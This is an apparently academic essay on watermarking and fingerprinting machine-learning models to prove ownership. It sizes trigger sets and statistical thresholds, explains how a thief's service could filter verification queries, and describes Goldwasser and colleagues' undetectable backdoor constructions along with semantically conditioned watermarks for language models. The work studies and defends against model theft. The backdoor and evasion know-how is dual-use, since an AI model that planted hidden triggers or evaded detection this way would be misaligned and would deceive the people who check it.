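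On the first two datasets, depth reveals something about the signature. Calzavara and colleagues call the attack ineffective, which is fair if the goal is to read the whole signature. Random guessing would do as well as 57 of 90 or 46 of 70 only about once in 100 tries. A more cautious attack that guessed only for trees at least one standard deviation from the average was right for 31 of 42 trees on the digits and 34 of 43 on the breast cancer data.

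The attacker in this experiment already knows that the forest has a mark, so the experiment doesn't measure whether an outsider can tell a marked forest from an unmarked one. The limits on tree size might be a clue. On the digits, the trees averaged 229.99 leaves with a standard deviation of 0.10, which fits 89 trees with 230 leaves and one with 229. On ijcnn1, all 80 trees had the same depth. This uniformity shows that a limit stopped the trees from growing, but many owners of unmarked forests set limits too. An outsider with similar training data could compare the forest with one trained in the usual way, but the paper doesn't test this.

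### Filtering verification queries

A service that runs a stolen model can leave the mark in place and block the owner's test. Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, describe a thief who knows how the owner generates triggers. They argue that this method has to be public, because otherwise a third party couldn't check that an input is a trigger. The thief generates some triggers, collects the same number of ordinary queries and trains a classifier to separate them. The service then gives a false answer to every query the classifier flags.

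They score a scheme's resistance as

2 · (1 − AUC),

where AUC is the probability that the thief's best classifier finds a random trigger more suspicious than a random ordinary query. A score of 0 means that it separates them perfectly, and 1 means that it can only guess. An AUC of 0.95 gives a score of 0.1. Any measured score is an upper limit, because the thief may find a better classifier than the ones in the test.

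Li and colleagues compared four kinds of trigger (random noise, images with out-of-range pixel values, images with a stamp, and images with a faint hidden pattern) on three image datasets. The triggers' scores fell as the thief collected more examples. Their scheme uses unaltered training images as triggers, as Namba and Sakuma's does, and gives them wrong labels derived from a hash of the images and the owner's key. It had the best scores, and its triggers still worked when the thief had many examples. With 100 triggers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.49%, about the same as for the other schemes.

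Using training images as triggers hides the queries, but a thief who has the same public dataset could find the triggers by running all of it through the model and listing the images it gets wrong. A large classifier usually fits its training data almost perfectly, so few other images would be on the list. The dataset's labels provide the reference that the answer test otherwise lacks. An owner who uses this method therefore needs triggers from private data.

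### More queries, more chances of being noticed

A service can detect a verification attempt without recognizing every query. If its filter flags each query independently with probability *r*, it flags at least one of *k* queries with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>k</sup>. At *r* = 1%, that probability is 18% for 20 queries and 63% for 100.

The filter also flags some ordinary queries, so one flag is weak evidence, but a service can count the flags for each client. Suppose the filter flags 3% of verification queries and 1% of ordinary ones. Using the rules in the table, the service would wrongly suspect about 0.3% of ordinary clients who send the same number of queries.

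| Queries from one client | Flags needed for suspicion | Ownership tests noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

While the owner tests the model for a mark, the service can use the owner's queries to gather evidence about the owner. More queries give both sides more evidence, so an owner who worries about filters should prefer triggers that an unmarked model is unlikely to match by chance, because they provide more bits of evidence per query.

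The owner can also hide the triggers among ordinary inputs. In Calzavara and colleagues' protocol, the judge submits a larger set of test data that contains the trigger set. With 100 triggers among 9,900 ordinary inputs, the service above would flag about 102 queries, compared with 100 for an ordinary client sending the same number. That count varies by about ten between clients, so the test would not stand out. However, it requires 100 times as many queries as sending the triggers alone. Spreading the test over several accounts would require fewer, if the service can't link them.

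### Natural queries from one subject

For language models, the owner can make every verification query an ordinary question. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, mark all of a model's answers in one domain, such as French, so any question in French can serve as a verification query. They train the model to imitate a text watermark that favours green tokens when it answers in French, while leaving its answers in other languages almost unchanged.

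The verifier joins all the answers and counts the green tokens. If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary and the answers contain *N* tokens, the test statistic is roughly

*Z* = (observed green share − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/*N*).

(The actual test removes repeated text and corrects the variance.) Suppose γ is one half and the mark is so weak that only 51% of the tokens are green. One answer of 200 tokens then gives *Z* = 0.3, which is almost no evidence. A thousand such answers give *Z* = 8.9, or about 62 bits. By combining answers from many queries, the owner can detect the mark even when each answer carries very little of it.

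Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 queries per test. They also asked the language model GPT-5-mini to judge whether queries and answers looked like part of a fingerprint test, using ordinary instructions from a public dataset for comparison. GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the ordinary instructions. It recognized the queries and answers of Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses random strings. It recognized none of the French queries or Scalable Fingerprinting's natural-language queries, and relatively few of the answers to them.

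The judge examined one query or answer at a time, but a service that normally answers in English could still notice a thousand French questions from one client. The owner should therefore choose a domain common among the service's users.

The mark's secrecy now depends on keeping the domain secret. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who knows the domain can block all questions in it, though this would also turn away real users. Existing tests for text watermarks can also find the mark if the tester knows the domain. The mark may also appear outside its domain. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examined a domain-limited mark of this kind and found that close to 35% of texts written for prompts from a different domain showed it at *p* < 0.01, a threshold that only about 1% of unmarked texts should meet. A thief could then collect marked text without knowing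 the domain.

Sun and colleagues also use natural questions for PROSE, for the same reason: unusual queries can expose the owner's intention. In training, they mix marked answers with an equal number of ordinary ones so that the private sentence structures don't spread to answers on other subjects. But the mark appears in nearly every answer on its own subject. Someone who compares those answers with the public base model's could notice the new pattern, even without knowing it is a mark.

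### Signature-based backdoors

Beyond the experimental failures described above, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whole classes of detectors must fail. They study a malicious company that trains a classifier for a customer, but a model owner could use the same constructions as watermarks.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. The signer has a secret key for signing messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The construction works as follows:

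1. The owner takes any finished two-class model and adds a small circuit that contains the public key.
2. The circuit treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the circuit reverses the model's answer. Otherwise the original answer stands.

The owner can turn any input into a trigger by signing it, which changes the input only slightly. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two models differ, even if they could read the model's entire code. In the earlier formula, *d* is so small that no feasible number of queries will reveal a difference.

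The theorem applies to every training method and requires only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The backdoor is also non-replicable, so someone who has seen many triggers still can't make a new one. An owner could therefore sign a fresh set of triggers for every dispute, which would solve the problem of triggers that work only once.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the circuit from someone who reads the parameters, and they leave open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and undetectable there. Although the mark cannot be detected from the model's answers, a thief who has the weights could find the circuit and remove it, or leave it in place and use the public key inside it to recognize every verification query with certainty.

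This watermark would not survive extraction, and neither would any other whose triggers the thief never submits. Further training is less of a threat, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and that gradient descent can't change. But a thief who tries to fine-tune such a network will notice that it doesn't change, which is suspicious.

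A thief can disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to an input, runs the model on several noisy copies and averages the results. If the noise is larger than the change that turns an input into a trigger, the trigger stops working, while ordinary predictions lose only a little accuracy under suitable smoothness conditions. The owner can respond by making larger changes or using error-correcting codes, which let the signature survive some noise.

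### Backdoors hidden in the random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the full weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, called a random Fourier feature model:

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* cos(2π(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *b<sub>i</sub>*))).

Normally the vectors *g<sub>i</sub>* and the phases *b<sub>i</sub>* are chosen at random and then fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights *w<sub>i</sub>*. The owner trains the model the same way but draws the vectors from a distribution with a secret direction. These vectors look like ordinary random ones. When the owner adds a secret key to an input, every phase shifts by about half a turn, which flips the sign of each cosine and so of the answer.

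Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of the same problems. If they are hard, no efficient test of the parameters, including any based on weight statistics, can do more than negligibly better than guessing.

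This theorem doesn't cover the networks that owners usually want to mark, because all the layers in those networks are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple one-layer network, but they leave open whether either backdoor can survive further training. The result also doesn't extend to ordinary trigger sets, which a model learns from altered training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that existing statistical defences would probably detect such backdoors.

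A larger problem for an ownership claim is that the owner adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then make new triggers. After one public test, the thief could pass the same test, and only the date of the owner's commitment would distinguish the owner from the thief.

Both theorems are also asymptotic. They describe how the advantage shrinks as the key or the model grows, but don't give a number of bits for a particular model. An owner would have to work that out from the best known attacks on the underlying problem, and would still need to calculate separately how often unmarked models pass.

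### Undetectable queries against a limited thief

Głuch and colleagues define undetectability for the queries instead of the model. The owner trains a classifier *f* with an error rate of at most ε and prepares *q* verification queries. A prover, who may be a thief, receives the full model and the queries and returns answers. The scheme is a watermark if it meets four conditions:

- *f* is accurate.
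- Some prover with as much computing power as the owner can answer the queries with an error rate of at most 2ε.
- Every prover below a certain size limit gets more than 2ε of them wrong.
- No such prover can tell the *q* queries from *q* ordinary inputs with more than a small advantage.

The test therefore looks for errors. An honest competitor answers correctly, while a thief who relies on the stolen model makes too many mistakes and can't tell which queries to avoid. The second condition is meant to protect independent developers, but as written it requires only that one prover pass. It doesn't limit the share of honest models that would fail, so an owner would still need to measure that share.

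Their main theorem states that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark of this kind, a defence that detects or withstands misleading queries, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack uses queries that look ordinary but mislead every model trained with similar resources. Such queries can't prove copying, because models that weren't copied fail on them too. The proof treats watermarking as a zero-sum game between owner and thief, and derives the three cases from both sides' best strategies.

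The theorem doesn't establish which of the three applies to a given task, and its proof gives no practical method for building the mark. The proof's watermark is also secure only against thieves with very little computing power. If learning the task takes a circuit of size *S*, the thief's circuit must be smaller than about √*S*. As a rough comparison, if training a model takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the thief's limit would be about 10<sup>12</sup>. A language model with 100 billion parameters uses that many to produce about five tokens, so a real thief would exceed the limit almost immediately.

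Głuch and colleagues also construct a specific task for which a watermark provably exists. The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate, so an error rate of 1% requires on the order of 100 queries. The thief's resources are again severely limited. For a task with VC dimension *d* (a standard measure of how varied the possible classifiers are), the owner's circuit has a size of about *d*/ε and the thief's only *d*/100. At an error rate of 1%, the owner's circuit would be roughly 10,000 times as large as the thief's.

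## Setting the parameters for one model and judging one claim

An owner has to choose a number of queries that allows for accidental passes, for a forger's search and for the number of claims and models that people test. Measured in bits, these allowances add up, so one inequality covers them all:

*k* · *D*(*t*‖*p*<sub>0</sub>) ≥ *B* + log<sub>2</sub> *F* + log<sub>2</sub> *C*.

The left side is the evidence from a result exactly at the threshold. On the right, *B* is the protection the owner wants left, in bits, *F* is the number of keys a forger can try, and *C* is the number of pairs of registered claims and tested models. The key must have at least as many bits as the total on the right, or guessing the key becomes easier than passing the test.

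The rule is slightly cautious because it allows the forger a full new search for every pair. It also assumes that a joint hash of all the triggers sets the labels. If claimants can adjust the triggers one at a time, a forger doesn't need to search, and adding queries hardly slows them down.

### An image classifier with ten classes

Suppose an owner trains a ten-class classifier on 50,000 images, sets the threshold at 60%, and wants 64 bits of protection against a forger who can try 2<sup>60</sup> keys. Trying that many keys would take a thousand machines about two weeks if each tried a billion per second. There is one claim and one suspect model, so *C* is 1 and adds nothing.

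The right side is 64 + 60 = 124 bits. Each query provides 1.083 bits at this threshold, so the owner needs 115 queries, of which 69 must match. The exact binomial sum gives 128 bits for that result, and by that measure 111 queries would be enough. The simpler formula that Kallas and Furon derive from Hoeffding's inequality would require 172 queries.

The next table changes one part of this design at a time.

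| Design | Bits per query | Bits needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.083 | 124 | 115 |
| No search by a forger | 1.083 | 64 | 60 |
| 2<sup>80</sup> tries, or a million pairs of claims and models | 1.083 | 144 | 133 |
| Threshold of 80% | 1.966 | 124 | 64 |
| Threshold of 50% | 0.737 | 124 | 169 |
| *p*<sub>0</sub> of 30% | 0.277 | 124 | 448 |
| Two classes (*p*<sub>0</sub> of 50%) | 0.029 | 124 | 4,269 |

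If the forger's search is a million times larger, the owner needs only 18 more queries. A mistake about *p*<sub>0</sub> has a much larger effect. If the owner picks plausible wrong labels by hand and an unmarked model matches 30% of them, the test needs almost four times as many queries. An owner who is unsure about one of the numbers should therefore choose a large *F* and focus on making the labels random.

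A 128-bit key is barely long enough for this design. With more than 16 pairs of claims and models, the right side exceeds 128 bits. A 256-bit key avoids the problem with no real drawback, provided the scheme uses all of it. iSeal, by Xiong and colleagues, draws a 128-bit key but, by its formula, reduces the seed for each layer of the secret encoder to 32 bits. An encoder with one layer would have only 2<sup>32</sup> possible versions, so the encoder needs at least four layers to preserve the strength of the key.

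### What the design costs the owner

The 115 triggers are 0.23% of the 50,000 training images, but the model may need to see each one several times. Poursiami and colleagues choose a total share of the training data for trigger copies, then repeat the triggers until the copies together reach that share. For a share of 1%, the owner in this example would use five copies of each trigger, or 575 in all.

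At that share, the two better-performing types of classifier learned at least 47.7 of 50 triggers on average and lost at most 0.58 percentage points of accuracy. A simpler type, which builds each class vector in a single pass over the data, matched between 3.0 and 7.7, about as many as an unmarked model. The owner should therefore test the finished model before registering the claim.

The design must also detect stolen copies whose watermark has weakened. The table compares thresholds of 60% and 50%, both of which meet the 124-bit requirement.

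| Share of the mark that survives | Missed with 69 of 115 required | Missed with 85 of 169 required |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 0.43% |
| 70% | 0.85% | about 1 in 37 million |
| 80% | about 1 in 4 million | practically never |

If the owner's own tests show that further training can reduce the match rate to 60%, the longer test is clearly better. But its 54 extra triggers raise the triggers' share of the training images to 0.34% and make the test easier to notice. If a service's filter flags 1% of verification queries, the chance that it flags at least one rises from 69% to 82%.

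Abstract-image triggers change almost none of the model's answers to ordinary inputs. Mislabeled training photographs change its answers to those 115 or 169 photographs and perhaps to close copies of them.

Triggers do more harm in DAWN because they are wrong answers to real customers. Szyller and colleagues size the trigger sets for a service with a million clients, each with a registered watermark, and aim to have 64 bits left after testing all of them. The rule above, with *C* at one million and no search term, therefore requires 84 bits. With ten classes and a threshold of 50%, they need 109 triggers, which give about 85 bits by the exact sum. A thief who needs 25,600 queries to copy a handwriting classifier would receive wrong answers to 0.43% of them. For a model with 256 classes and a thief who sends 100,000 queries, 27 triggers are enough, which is 0.027% of the queries.

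Adding triggers doesn't protect DAWN against a forger's search. DAWN has to answer each query immediately and consistently, so it can't wait for the whole set of inputs and hash them together. It therefore has to rely on the registration date to protect against fitted keys.

### A language model with 100 natural questions

The classifier's 64 bits come from choosing the labels at random. A language model whose watermark appears in ordinary answers has no randomly chosen labels, so a claim about its watermark can be only as strong as the measurements on unmarked models.

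Suppose an owner marks a model through its sentence structure, as Sun and colleagues do in PROSE, and plans to ask 100 natural questions. The owner first puts the same questions to 20 unmarked models, each built on a different, unrelated base model. The calibration figures are invented. Nineteen of the models never match, and one matches on a single question. For that model, the 95% upper limit on *p*<sub>0</sub> is 4.7%.

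With this limit, the rule gives a threshold of 50 matches for 124 bits. A marked model that matches 96 times would pass easily, so the design would be as strong as the classifier's if no other model has a higher match rate and the questions are independent. Testing 20 models cannot establish either assumption to anything near 64 bits.

A calibration can support a stronger or weaker claim depending on what counts as one observation. *SHield* (2026), which marks models of moving three-dimensional scenes, reports no false matches in 1,600 trials on 80 models of 16 scenes. The 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 0.19% if each trial counts as one observation, 3.68% if each model does, and 17.07% if each scene does. These limits support 9 bits, 5 bits and less than 3 bits, respectively. The paper warns that the 0.19% limit is too optimistic because trials on the same model share a payload,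 and that even the models aren't fully independent.

A confidence margin doesn't solve this. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on models that control robots, sets the threshold at a high percentile of scores from unmarked references. It then allows for sampling error by adding

ε = √(ln(2/β) / (2*N*))

to the nominal false-positive rate, where *N* is the number of scores and 1 − β is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, 2,000 scores give a margin of 3 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million. However many scores there are, they still come from only two reference models.

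The calibration must also match the conditions of the test. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) examined services that start a conversation with the model a customer pays for and then switch to a cheaper one. Because models imitate the style of the conversation so far, tests calibrated on new conversations wrongly flagged genuine models in long ones, in the worst case every time. Tian's alternative generates reference answers from the claimed model with the same conversation history and ranks the suspect answer among them. In a test on two commercial models, it raised false alarms 5.6% of the time. Across six pairs of models, it detected 81% of the substitutions after four turns.

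With ranking, the owner in the example can also say that if the suspect is an unrelated model comparable to the 20 in the calibration, it has at most a 1 in 21 chance of scoring higher than all of them. That is a little over 4 bits, and it requires no assumption about independent questions or the shape of the distribution. A suspect that matches 97 times when no other model matches more than once is obviously far more unusual than that, but 20 models are too few to estimate how much more. The owner should therefore report the counts together with the 1 in 21, not a probability of 2<sup>−64</sup>.

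An owner who needs 64 bits has to use random labels again. PROSE uses four sentence structures per subject, and a joint hash could assign one of them to each question. An unmarked model would then match at most one question in four on average, whichever structures it tends to favour, and 87 matches out of 100 would give about 127 bits. Nobody has tested this version. Its drawback is that a model can't predict the hash for questions it has never seen, so it would have to memorise these 100, and the owner could no longer use fresh questions for every test.

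### What a judge should demand

A judge should settle the following points, in order, before anyone queries the suspect model. Each query reveals a trigger, and a claimant who has seen the model's answers can adjust the rest of the claim to fit them.

1. Proof of the registration date. The commitment must be older than the suspect model's release and must cover the claimant's model, the triggers, their order and their labels. In Szyller and colleagues' protocol, a registered watermark counts only if the owner published the commitment to the model first. A suspect who contests the result gives the judge the model privately. The judge checks that it answers the triggers as the online service does, then looks up when the suspect registered it.
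2. An account of how the claimant made the triggers and labels. The judge should be able to repeat every step from the key to the labels, and the claimant must not have chosen the key's source freely. In iSeal, a registration authority draws the key and picks the secret texts, only the judge may query the suspect, and each dispute uses a different text.
3. The exact tail probability at the threshold. The claimant states *k*, the required number of matches and *p*<sub>0</sub>, and the judge recomputes the binomial sum.
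4. Calibration on independent models. The judge runs the claimant's triggers on unrelated models for the same task, including some that the claimant could not have tested before registering, under the conditions planned for the suspect. If these models match much more often than *p*<sub>0</sub> predicts, the calculated probability is worthless.
5. The number of attempts. The judge asks how many keys the claimant registered and how many models the claimant tested, checks the first number against the registry, and subtracts the corresponding bits. The claimant gets one run, with no repeats.

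The judge checks the date first because this is easy to do and excludes most fitted keys. But the date doesn't show how the claimant made the triggers, so the judge has to ask about that separately.

An example from DeepTracer shows why the judge should examine the labels before the probability. DeepTracer considers someone who builds their own verification set to claim a marked ten-class model. It assumes the model puts each input in the mark's target class with a probability of about one in ten. With 2,000 queries and a threshold of 20%, the chance of passing is then about 2<sup>−133</sup>. But if that probability is 25%, the claim practically always passes. Ordinary photographs of the target class would pass even more easily.

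As Liu and colleagues point out, the judge should use the same basic threshold for every claim. The fifth demand can therefore raise that threshold for a particular claimant but not lower it.

### A claim that holds up

Both of the following claims are hypothetical. In the first, an owner registers a ten-class classifier in February, and a competitor releases a similar one in August. The owner's commitment covers the model, 115 abstract images and a 256-bit key from the registry. The labels are produced by hashing the key and all the images together, and the judge recomputes them and gets the same labels.

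The registered threshold is 69 matches, which corresponds to 128 bits. The judge runs the triggers on 12 unrelated classifiers, and each matches between 7 and 16 times. Random labels should produce 11.5 matches on average, so these results give no evidence that the triggers transfer.

The registry lists eight keys under the owner's name, and the owner has tested 500 services. These 4,000 pairs of key and service add 12 bits to the requirement, raising it from 124 to 136 bits. The judge therefore raises the threshold to 72 matches before querying the suspect, shuffles the triggers and runs the test once.

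The suspect model returns 83 of the 115 assigned labels, or 72%. The exact tail probability is 2<sup>−186</sup>. After subtracting 60 bits for a forger's search and 12 for the 4,000 pairs, 114 bits remain, well above the target of 64. The 32 missed labels don't weaken the claim, because further training could easily have erased part of the mark. The judge can conclude that the competitor's model derives from the owner's.

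### A claim that fails with every trigger matching

In the second claim, the accuser registered 200 altered photographs with wrong labels in January, and the accused developer released a ten-class model in June. The model returns the assigned label for all 200 photographs. If each label has a one in ten chance of matching, the probability of all 200 matching by chance is 10<sup>−200</sup>, or 664 bits. By this measure alone, the second claim is far stronger than the first.

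The registration date is genuine and the arithmetic is correct, so a judge who checked only those would accept the claim. But the accuser can't derive the labels from a key and says they were "selected for reliability", so the figure of one in ten has no basis. The judge could reject the claim for that reason alone.

Suppose the judge then tests ten unrelated models, four of them released after January. Three match all 200 triggers, and the other seven match at least 191. The photographs evidently mislead almost any model trained for this task, as Liu and colleagues' transferable examples do.

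If we rank the accused model among the ten and count ties against the accuser, an unrelated model would have about a 4 in 11 chance of doing this well. This reduces the evidence from 664 bits to about one and a half. The accuser would have to prove copying with other evidence, if there is any, such as server logs or a former employee's testimony.
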